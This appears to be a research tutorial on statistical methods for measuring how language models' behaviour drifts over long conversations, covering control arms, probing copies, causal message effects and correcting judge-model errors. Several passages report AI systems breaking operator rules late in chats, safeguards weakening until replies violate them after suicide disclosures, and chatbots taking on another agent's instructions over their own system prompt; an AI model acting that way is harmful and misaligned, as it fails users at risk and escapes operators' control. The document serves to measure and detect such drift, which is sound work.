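# Statistical methods for measuring behavioural drift across long conversations

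## What drift within a conversation is and what data it leaves

Behavioural drift within a conversation is a systematic change in a language model's behaviour as the conversation gets longer. For example, a support assistant has drifted if it follows its instructions in the opening exchanges but breaks them more often an hour later, even though nobody has altered the model. To measure drift, an evaluator scores replies at many points in many conversations and tests whether the scores change with position more than they would by chance.

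A turn is one user message together with the model's reply, and a conversation is a sequence of turns in which the model receives everything that came before. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* uses "turn" in this sense, but *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls each single message a turn and the pair a "round". Readers comparing studies therefore have to check the unit first.

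Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the reply at turn t as r(t) = f(p, h(t−1), u(t)), where f is the model, p is the system message (the operator's standing instructions), h(t−1) is the history of all earlier messages and replies, and u(t) is the new user message. Because the model and its instructions stay fixed, any change in behaviour must come from the history, the new message or chance. Users may make harder requests late in a chat, so a drift study needs a comparison that holds the user messages constant.

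Companies encountered drift in their products before researchers had a method for measuring it. In February 2023 Microsoft capped its new Bing chatbot at 5 turns per session, because very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes an earlier company post that described the problem in sessions of 15 or more questions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may at first point a user who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline, then many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards.

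Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) describes appropriate replies in brief exchanges and guardrails that weakened in longer ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the failure still occurs.

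Systematic measurement began in 2024, when Li and colleagues had two copies of one chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." They went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe (a fixed test question) and had the model answer again. A short program scored how well each answer followed the system prompt, from 0 to 1. On average over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less and gradually took on its partner's instructions. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes, with 20 conversations for each of nine models, and found more drift in larger models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that such designs mix the effect of conversation length with the effect of the other model.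 Their own dialogues run for over 100 rounds and take user messages from a shared pool instead.

### Random variation and model updates

A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable reply on one run and a violation on the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures this noise with a null test, which takes two independent samples from the same unchanged model and treats any difference between them as noise. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of GPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Kaplan studies change after further training, but an evaluator can apply the null test within conversations by drawing two sets of replies at the same turn of the same conversations.

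Changes between releases are also called drift, and they can contaminate a study of long conversations. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, observed both kinds of change. They ran 20-turn chats in which a simulated user voiced delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the user to outside help at similar overall rates, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased towards the end. An average over all turns would have hidden this difference in drift, although the curves are rough, with 14 conversations per model. They found the change between releases by comparing their October tests of ChatGPT-5, run through the programming interface, with tests from August. Under the same endpoint name, the ratio of harmful to helpful behaviours had gone from roughly ten to one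 to roughly one to ten.

An evaluator who collects short chats in August and long ones in October could mistake a model update between the two for drift. Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the model version where the provider allows it, and otherwise by running short and long conversations in parallel over the same few days.

### The running example

Suppose a shop's support assistant is told never to promise a refund. An evaluator collects 100 chats of 40 turns each and marks each reply 0 if it keeps this rule and 1 if it breaks it. The data form a table of 4,000 rows, one per reply, with three columns: chat number, turn number and mark. Suppose also, for now, that every mark is correct and every chat runs its full length.

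The true rule-breaking rate, which a real evaluator would not know, rises in a straight line from 10% to 20%:

rate(t) = 10% + 10% × (t − 1)/39

That is about a quarter of a percentage point per turn, and it leads to 600 expected violations among the 4,000 replies.

| Turn | True rate | Expected violations in 100 chats | Range that holds about 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0 | 4–16 |
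| 10 | 12.3% | 12.3 | 6–19 |
| 20 | 14.9% | 14.9 | 8–22 |
| 30 | 17.4% | 17.4 | 10–25 |
| 40 | 20.0% | 20.0 | 12–28 |

The ranges overlap heavily. The true rate rises between turns 10 and 11, but the observed count falls in more than 40% of samples. A single conversation has only about six violations spread over 40 turns, so it is nearly useless for measuring drift. Li and colleagues averaged over many conversations for this reason.

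Violation rates also differ between chats. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the marks' variance that lies between conversations, is 0.2. At the average violation rate of 15%, a mark has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. A fifth of that is 0.0255, and its square root is 0.16, so the chats' violation rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Some chats have almost no violations, while others have them in a third of their replies or more. Because marks from the same chat resemble each other, 4,000 marks grouped in chats carry less information than 4,000 independent marks would.

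### Four shapes of trajectory

A rate can rise from 10% to 20% in several ways. It may jump in the first few turns and then stay level, a pattern *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found in long coding sessions.

It may also climb gradually, as in the running example. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a similarly gradual decline in how faithfully seven models played an assigned character. The decline was steeper when users set tasks than when they interviewed the character. Drift does not always make behaviour worse. In the same dialogues, the models refused more unsafe requests as time went on, because they were returning towards their default behaviour.

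Abrupt change is a third possibility. Townsend (2026), in *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*, reports on a mathematical model from George Washington University that aims to predict when a locally run chatbot tips into bad behaviour during a conversation. Sudden changes are easy to miss in averages. If 89 of the 100 chats kept a steady 10% rate to the end, while the other 11 switched, each at its own random turn, to breaking the rule in every reply, the average curve would again climb in nearly a straight line from 10% to about 20%. The evaluator has to look at individual chats to distinguish this from gradual drift. The difference matters to an operator because gradual drift calls for a general fix, while sudden switches call for an alarm that catches the few bad chats.

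Finally, drift may rise and then level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) define context drift as a model's outputs gradually diverging from behaviour consistent with the user's goal. At each turn they measured the distance between a test model's word probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, and found that it fluctuated around a stable level. They also regressed the change in distance from one turn to the next on the current distance. The slopes were negative, which they interpreted as a force pulling the model back toward the stable level.

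That second step seems too strong. Scores that vary randomly around a fixed level, each independent of the last, give a slope of −1, and the slopes without reminders ranged from −0.96 to −1.43. The controlled task that produced them also lasted just eight turns. The data are consistent with a plateau over a short stretch, but they are weak evidence about what maintains it or whether it would last to turn 40.

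The kind of conversation affects drift, as does its length. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that coding chats kept models in their usual persona, while emotionally charged ones made them drift from it.

### From a question to a number

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, such as the difference between the rule-breaking rates at turn 40 and turn 1, averaged over chats of this kind. In the running example, the true value of this difference is 10 percentage points. The question "Does the assistant drift?" is too vague to be an estimand.

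The null hypothesis is the claim that the difference is zero. Suppose the evaluator happens to observe exactly 10 violations at turn 1 and 20 at turn 40. Chance alone could open a gap, and the standard error gives its typical size:

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.40) / 100] ≈ 0.045

The first two terms are the variances of the marks at the two turns. The third term is subtracted because both sets of marks come from the same chats. In that term, 0.2 is the ICC, and 0.30 and 0.40 are the two standard deviations. The observed difference is therefore 10 points, with a standard error of 4.5.

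The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. Here it is about 0.03, which is statistically significant by the usual threshold of 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the assistant is free of drift.

The 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 1 to 19 points, is more useful for most purposes. If an evaluator repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, but it is too wide to show whether the problem is trivial or serious.

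Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For a true rise of 10 points, this comparison has a power of about 60%, so about four in ten evaluators who ran it would find no significant change and might report that the assistant is stable. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change is still compatible with a finding of "no change". If the evaluator had counted 10 violations at both turns, the interval would have run from −7 to +7 points, which is not evidence of stability if a rise of 5 points would matter. Part of the weakness is avoidable, because the comparison ignores the 38 turns in between.

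### Which question calls for which method

Trend models use every turn to estimate how much behaviour changes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot safety with deluded and distressed users, fits mixed-effects models, a form of regression that gives each conversation and each simulated persona its own baseline. For the support chats, such a model would estimate the rise per turn while allowing some chats to start out worse than others.

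To find the turn from which behaviour differs, an evaluator can test each turn against the first, correcting for the number of tests, or use a time-series model to detect a break. A straight-line trend is unsuitable because it assumes that the change begins immediately and continues throughout the conversation.

If a single violation is enough to cause harm, the time until the first one matters most. It can be analysed with survival models, which medical statisticians use for the time until death or relapse. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies them to 36,951 turns from nine language models under adversarial pressure and treats the first inconsistent answer as the event. This approach leaves out everything after the first failure, so a chat with one failure can look the same as a chat with twenty.

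All of these methods need a score chosen beforehand. When the evaluator does not yet know how replies are changing, embedding measures can help. They turn each text into a vector, placing texts of similar meaning close together, and track how the vectors move. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) combines such measures with word counts. Over the turns, vocabulary narrowed and the conversations moved further from their opening topic, yet similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell. An evaluator who counted only repeated words might have concluded that the models were repeating the same ideas.

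## Setting up a comparison that isolates the effect of the conversation

A rise in rule-breaking from 10% at turn 1 to 20% at turn 40 can come from a change in what customers ask rather than from drift. Suppose the shop's assistant breaks its rule in 10% of replies to easy messages and 30% of replies to refund demands, at any point in a chat. If no customers demand a refund at turn 1 and half do at turn 40, the observed rate rises from 10% to 20% even though the conversation history has no effect.

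Some test sets deliberately make requests harder as the conversation goes on. In the multi-turn part of *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), a benchmark of how well models follow custom rules, dialogues begin with permitted requests and gradually move to prohibited ones. This makes a good stress test, but because turn number and request difficulty increase together, we can't tell which of them causes a rising violation rate.

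The average drift rate can also rise because the mix of conversations changes between early and late turns. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 voice sessions in older adults' care and labels 455 of the agent's 4,338 turns as drift. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of turns labelled as drift rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to a peak of 38% about two-thirds of the way through. In sessions on social wellness, it never exceeded 11%. If the physical sessions also ran longer, they would make up most of the late turns in a pooled sample, and this alone would raise the average.

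A reply at turn 40 follows far more text than a reply at turn 1, and long inputs can degrade a model's answers whatever they contain.

In the notation r(t) = f(p, h(t−1), u(t)), a fair comparison keeps the instructions p and the user message u the same and changes only the history h:

D(t) = average score of f(p, h(t−1), u) − average score of f(p, h₀, u)

Here h₀ is a reference history that replaces h. The evaluator has to decide which message to use as u, how to produce h, and what to use as h₀.

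### Natural replies or fixed probes

Natural replies are what users actually received, and collecting them takes no extra work, but u changes from turn to turn. A probe keeps u constant. For example, the shop's evaluator could ask "Can you promise I'll get my money back?" at turns 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40. However, a probe measures only the behaviour it is designed to test, and a model may respond to an artificial question differently from a real customer's.

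*TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's reply within a conversation to the same model's reply to an equivalent single-turn prompt. If the conversational replies win fewer than 50% of these comparisons, the model does worse in conversation than its general ability would predict. This method keeps requests varied, but someone has to rewrite each late message so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "What about the other one?" is meaningless without the earlier messages, and a rewritten version may be easier to answer.

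### Probing a copy of the conversation

If the evaluator asks a probe question in the live chat, the question and its answer become part of the history. An assistant that refuses a refund at turn 10 then has a recent example of keeping the rule, which may well make it more likely to keep the rule at turn 20.

Ding and colleagues keep probes from affecting the conversation with a procedure they call snapshot-then-probe. They save the conversation at a chosen point, add the probe to a copy, record the reply and discard the copy, while the original continues unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues use a similar method with their paired chatbots. The evaluator can run any number of probes at any point without one affecting another.

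Probing copies of a conversation takes extra computation because each copy sends the history to the model again. For the shop, one probe at five points in each of 100 chats adds 500 calls, some with 39 turns of text before the probe. The evaluator also needs access to everything the model had at each of those points, which is hard to get in a consumer product with hidden memory. A single probe after the last turn doesn't need a copy.

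### Scripted and adaptive users

A scripted user sends the same messages in every run, which makes runs easy to compare, but it cannot follow up on a weak answer. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compares fixed test conversations with user messages that a second model writes in response to the model under test. The fixed conversations fell short on the five newer models.

Adaptive users are better at finding failures, but they make drift harder to measure. A simulated customer who pushes harder after each refusal makes the later turns more difficult, and two assistants that reply differently will face different questions.

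An evaluator can combine the two by recording adaptive conversations once and replaying the user's side. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded user messages while editing the model's earlier replies and letting it write new ones. The results hold only for those recorded messages, because a real user might have reacted differently to the changed replies.

Some benchmarks also fix the assistant's side of the history. *CONFETTI* (2025), which tests whether models call software functions correctly during a conversation, places reference answers in the context. According to the paper, a model can learn from these correct examples and score artificially well at later turns. In a drift study, that improvement could hide a real decline.

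### Choosing a control arm

The simplest control arm is a fresh context, in which the model sees only its instructions and the probe. The difference between this arm and the real conversation combines the effects of length, topic, tone and content. A filler arm replaces the history with meaningless text of the same length and turn structure. An unrelated-conversation arm uses a real conversation about a different topic.

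Suppose the shop's evaluator asks the refund probe after each kind of history, all but the fresh context being 39 turns long, and that the true rates are these:

| History before the probe | Violation rate | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – |
| Filler | 12% | 2 points, from length and turn structure |
| Unrelated support chat | 17% | 5 points, from real support talk in general |
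| The chat itself | 20% | 3 points, from this chat's own content |

The comparison with each control shows drift, but the effects are 10, 8 and 3 points. Splitting the effect into parts takes much more data than detecting it. With 100 probes in each arm, the 3-point step has a standard error of between 5 and 6 points.

A well-chosen control can change the explanation of a result. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests how agents cope when users revise their requests. Its control conversations have the same number of turns and similar message lengths, but no revisions. On most task families, the control scores were much closer to the single-turn scores than the revised-conversation scores were, so the revisions caused most of the drop. On 21 school mathematics problems, however, the score fell from 0.952 in a single turn to 0.667 in both the revised and the control conversations. Without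 the control, researchers would have wrongly attributed that drop to the revisions.

An evaluator can also isolate the effect of the model's own earlier replies. In the replay study, Li and colleagues kept the user's messages and replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 2,973 conversations, but they rose by 0.223 in function-calling tasks and fell by 0.133 in coding, perhaps because the model needs its earlier drafts when coding. On 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when the word was repeated to match each reply's original length. The shorter history therefore does not seem to explain the effect, though the lengths were matched by words and not by the tokens that models process.

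### ContextEcho

ContextEcho, the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, combines fixed probes, discarded copies and a filler arm to test whether models keep their usual assistant manner during long coding work. Its 57 sessions, donated by 29 users of the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, range from 28 to 2,484 user turns. The main session has 1,242 turns, made up of 9,643 messages, or agent steps. Ding and colleagues took snapshots of it at 12 positions.

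The 25 probes ask about identity, experience, preferences, the relationship with the user, and coding. The main comparison of 23 models uses the five coding probes, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge scores each reply from 0, for a personal opinion stated without any hedge, to 3, for a fully assistant-like answer. The drift gap is then:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

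A positive gap means the real session made the model less assistant-like. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of +0.83.

Seventeen of the 23 models had gaps of at least 0.30 in absolute value, and all 17 gaps were positive. Among models tested at all 12 positions, gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +0.83. Kimi K2.6 reached +1.00, but at a single position.

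Two checks address the probes. Factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" gave a gap of zero in 21 of 22 models, so the session did not simply disrupt every answer. This check is easy to pass because a one-word answer leaves little room for a personal tone. The second check removed the sentence before each probe that told the model to set the coding task aside. Without that sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score after the real session rose from 0.66 to 0.92. But the gap was +1.18, close to the gap of about 1.1 with the sentence, so the wording affected the scores more than it affected the gap.

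To measure how drift changed over time, Ding and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions. The average gap was +0.165, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.20 when they resampled whole sessions, but whether it was positive or negative depended on which of five judge models did the scoring. Drift had appeared by the first checkpoint, then fell slightly, by about 0.04 between the early and late thirds of a session. Compaction, the automatic summarizing of a long history, neither reset nor amplified the drift.

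The first checkpoint came about a tenth of the way through, or more than 200 turns into the longest sessions. Denser sampling of the main session showed that a gap can appear much earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of +0.68 after a single agent step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at +0.04 after five steps and +0.68 after 25, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear onset within 1,500 steps. An evaluator who first measured the support chats at turn 10 could miss an early change like this and see only the stable scores that followed it.

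There is also reason for caution about the later decline, because the corpus measurements used a fixed-length window of each session, so the context did not get longer at later positions. When Ding and colleagues supplied the full history, the change from start to end was +0.01, but the interval ran from −0.17 to +0.18, which is wide enough to include a further drift as large as the average gap.

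An extension in September 2026 applied the same method to newer models. The gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6. The problem therefore persists in some newer models, but not all.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Filler controls for length and turn structure, but it differs from a coding session in nearly everything else, including language, task and tone. When Ding and colleagues replaced the actual session with shuffled or unrelated real sessions, the scores changed by less than 0.02. The shift therefore seems to come from real coding work as a type of text, not from the events of one particular session.

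Meaningless filler text also affects the score. In another comparison, the gap was +0.200 against filler and +0.684 against no prior context, so the filler alone must have lowered the score by about 0.48. An evaluator who used only a fresh-context control would have reported an effect more than three times as large.

### When another model wrote the history

The main ContextEcho session was with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so nearly all the models in the comparison were continuing another model's transcript and may have been imitating Claude's manner. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that drift in a model's own sessions remains untested.

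Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured what a borrowed history does. Model A writes every reply except the last, and model B writes the last one. The baseline is a dialogue in which B writes everything:

Δ(A→B) = average of [score when A hands over to B − score when B writes throughout]

The experiment covered all 81 combinations of nine models, using 200 dialogues from each of two benchmarks. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds requirements such as a format or a keyword, and the last reply succeeds only if it meets all of them. Histories borrowed from another model changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. In CoQA, a series of ten questions about a passage, the effect on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, reached about 4 points in either direction.

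Of the 72 pairings of different models, 18 had significant effects at the 5% level on Multi-IF and 16 did on CoQA. Chance alone would produce about four on each. GPT-5-nano gained the most, 13 points, when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that stronger models establish a compliant format that weaker models then continue.

The paper also models each effect as a constant plus one term for the model that wrote the history and one for the model that continued it. These terms explain 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. So some models are generally more sensitive than others to histories written by another model, and a ranking such as ContextEcho's may partly reflect that sensitivity. However, the dialogues are too short to show how the effect develops over 40 turns.

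If the shop replays last year's transcripts through a new assistant, it measures a handover of this kind. To measure the new assistant's own drift, the shop should keep only the customers' messages and let the new assistant write all the replies.

### Ordinary variation between runs

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make the model deterministic. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two older models many times. At temperature 0, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. At 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer. These figures count any change of wording, so they overstate changes in behaviour.

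Behavioural scores from small samples can also be unstable. At one position, Ding and colleagues first measured a gap of −1.00 for DeepSeek V3 with five replies per arm, then +0.44 with 125 replies per arm. Empty outputs from the provider had contributed to the first figure, but small samples also gave misleading results elsewhere. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap after one agent step fell from +0.60 to +0.24 in a larger sample and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

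Adding an arm of repeated fresh runs is a useful safeguard. Harshavardhan (2026) does this in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asking a question once on its own, once with four neutral follow-ups, and five times in separate contexts. The separate runs serve as a null test like Kaplan's. They also test the measurement procedure, because independent runs have no real order and should show no trend.

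In this study, the mismatch between Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.327 in the first fresh run to 0.005 in the second, then stayed near zero. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement that conversation suppresses. But a model cannot improve from one run to the next if the runs share no context, so a fault in the data or the scoring is more likely. That probable fault and the small sample of 15 questions per model make the findings weak evidence, though the design is still worth copying.

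Repeated runs matter most when an evaluator selects failures and tries to repair them. Suppose the shop takes every chat that broke the rule at turn 40 and regenerates that reply without changing anything. If two draws of the same reply have a correlation of 0.2, as two replies from the same chat do, the chance of a second violation is 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 36%. The other 64% of failures would disappear by chance, and any edit to the history would appear to have fixed them.

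Li and colleagues faced this problem in the replay study when they replaced one earlier reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Scores rose by an average of 0.148 compared with the original recordings. For 40 conversations with one model, they also replayed each conversation without the edit, and the gain over this fairer baseline was 0.085. They report that at least one edit helped in 63.7% of the 237 conversations, but they tried about six edits in each, which made finding one more likely. When they ran 60 of the edits with the largest effects three times at temperature 0, only 43 gave the same result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

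### Randomizing a message at one turn

An evaluator may also want to know whether one failure, such as an improper refund promise, leads to more. Comparing chats that have a violation at turn 20 with chats that don't would show a difference even if that violation had no influence on other replies, because some chats are more prone to violations than others. In the running example, with an average violation rate of 15% and a correlation of 0.2, this variation alone would produce a 20-point difference, with violations in about 32% of the other replies in chats with a violation at turn 20 and 12% in the rest.

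Isolating the effect of the conversation history is difficult because the history is itself an outcome. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) analyses this problem for experiments in which people talk to an AI system. A person's character influences both the final outcome and what they say, which in turn influences the system's next message. In the support chats, a customer's persistence could similarly influence both the messages and the outcome.

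They separate several estimands that researchers tend to run together. Randomly assigning chats to an irritable or a calm simulated customer identifies the effect of that assignment. It does not identify the effect of an irritable message at turn 20, because by then the two groups have different histories. To estimate that, the evaluator has to randomize at turn 20 itself:

effect = average of [Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)] over the eligible chats

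H is the history up to that point, a and a′ are the two possible messages, and Y(H, a) is the outcome that would follow message a. For the question about refund promises, the evaluator could let each chat run to turn 20, toss a coin to decide whether to insert a reply that promises a refund or one that declines, and score the assistant's reply at turn 21. The two groups have the same mix of histories on average, so a systematic difference in violations must come from the inserted reply.

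Fresh and Shin call this a local message effect. It applies to turn 20, after histories like these, and does not measure the effect of a promise at turn 5 or the accumulated effect of ten promises. The inserted replies may also differ in length or friendliness, so the evaluator should use several wordings of each. If the evaluator measures the outcome later, for example at turn 40, dropping the chats that ended early could reintroduce bias, because the inserted reply may have affected which customers stayed.

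Health researchers face a similar problem in micro-randomized trials, which randomize a treatment many times for each participant. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes HeartSteps, in which the treatment is a suggestion to be active and the outcome is the number of steps over the next 30 minutes. Researchers want to estimate the causal excursion effect. *Data integration methods for micro-randomized trials* (2024) explains that the participant follows the trial's random treatment policy up to one point and then takes an "excursion" from it.

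This effect is an average over earlier treatments. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026), which covers yes-or-no outcomes like the support chats' marks, points out that the effect therefore depends on the trial's randomization probabilities. If every customer message has a 50% chance of being angry, a message at turn 20 follows nine or ten angry ones on average. With a 5% chance, it follows about one. The assistant may react differently to a first outburst than to a tenth, so two sound experiments with different probabilities can give different answers. An evaluator should therefore report the probabilities along with the effect.

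## Scoring turns with a judge that makes mistakes

So far, every mark in the running example has been correct. In practice, few evaluators can pay people to read 4,000 replies, so they usually use a judge, a second language model that reads each reply and marks whether it breaks the rule. Judges make mistakes, some of which look exactly like drift.

### Which errors can create drift

Random error in a judge's scores makes drift harder to see but does not create it. If a judge rates the same reply's politeness as 3 out of 5 on one run and 4 on the next, the scores become noisier, but the curve of average scores across turns keeps its shape.

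A judge with the same bias at every turn moves the whole curve up or down but leaves the difference between turns 1 and 40 unchanged. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand long dialogues, found a similar effect across models. One of its three judges was 3 to 4 percentage points more lenient, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed because the leniency applied to nearly all of them.

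Error that changes with turn position is the dangerous kind. For yes-or-no marks, two numbers describe a judge's mistakes: sensitivity, the share of true violations it flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable replies it passes. The rate of flagged replies is then:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the violations that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. Suppose the support assistant does not drift at all and breaks its rule in 10% of replies throughout. The judge's sensitivity stays at 0.80, but its specificity falls from 0.98 at turn 1 to 0.90 at turn 40:

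turn 1: 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 9.8%

turn 40: 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 17.0%

The observed rate rises by 7.2 points although the assistant has not changed. Specificity has a large effect because 90% of the replies are acceptable, and the judge could wrongly flag any of them. An equal fall in sensitivity would have lowered the observed rate by only 0.8 points.

Rearranging the equation shows why constant error cannot do this:

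observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a flat true rate gives a flat observed rate, but a real change looks smaller than it is. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the observed change is 0.78 times the true change, so a true rise from 10% to 20% appears as a rise from 9.8% to 17.6%, or 7.8 points. An evaluator who has only the judge's marks could not distinguish this real doubling from the false drift above.

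A judge's error can change with position even if the judge has no information about the turn number, for example because replies may get longer. In ContextEcho, Ding and colleagues asked four Claude models to reply with a single command and nothing else. The median reply was 1.5 to 10 times as long after a real coding session as after filler. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless padding to answers and measured how much this biased the judges. The bias score was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the least affected ones. If late replies are longer, a judge with this bias will make different mistakes on them.

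### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have marked. In the example without drift, separate calibration at each end recovers the true rate:

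turn 1: (0.098 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.078 / 0.78 = 10%

turn 40: (0.170 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.070 / 0.70 = 10%

Many evaluators would calibrate only once, because human labels are expensive. The table shows how this affects the estimated rise between turns 1 and 40.

| Calibration | Real drift, constant judge | No drift, worsening judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 points | 7.2 points |
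| Early turns only | 10.0 points | 9.2 points |
| Early and late turns pooled | 10.0 points | 9.7 points |
| Early and late turns separately | 10.0 points | 0.0 points |
| True rise | 10.0 points | 0.0 points |

When the judge gets worse, correcting its scores with a single calibration is more misleading than leaving them uncorrected, because the correction counts the extra false alarms as real violations and then scales them up.

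*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data when comparing two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. The raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval for Gemma's lead then ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge's accuracy can differ between early and late turns in the same way.

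Fiedler recommends estimating J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each group and checking whether J differs between groups. A clear difference rules out shared calibration, but shared calibration can still be unsafe when no clear difference is found. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction turned a true gap of 0.3 points into a significant gap of 8.9 points in the wrong direction.

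J can also stay constant while sensitivity and specificity both change. If sensitivity rose from 0.80 to 0.88 as specificity fell from 0.98 to 0.90, J would stay at 0.78, but the observed rate would rise from 9.8% to 17.8% without any drift. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler also asks them to report both.

### How calibration affects the interval

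Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so the confidence interval has to include their uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this variance for the corrected rate θ:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged replies, and the calibration set contains m₀ acceptable replies and m₁ violations. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from calibration. The denominator magnifies all three, especially when the judge is poor.

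Suppose the evaluator has judge marks for the 100 replies at turn 40 and human labels for 200 late replies from other chats, 20 of them violations. In the example without drift, the corrected rate of 10% has a standard error of 6.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from 0% to about 22%. Leaving out the calibration terms would reduce the standard error to 5.4 points and make the interval too narrow. With equally large calibration sets at both ends, the difference between turns 1 and 40 has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 4.5 points in the earlier example with perfect marks.

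Lee and colleagues tested their corrected interval in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers. The judge accepted 30% of incorrect answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true accuracy levels. Except at a few levels, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On real human votes comparing chatbots, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, so a drift of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

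### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average mistake without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

estimate = judge's rate on all replies − (judge's rate − human rate) on the labelled replies

At turn 40, this gives 17% − (17% − 10%) = 10%. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance. If the judge is nearly useless, the weight approaches zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

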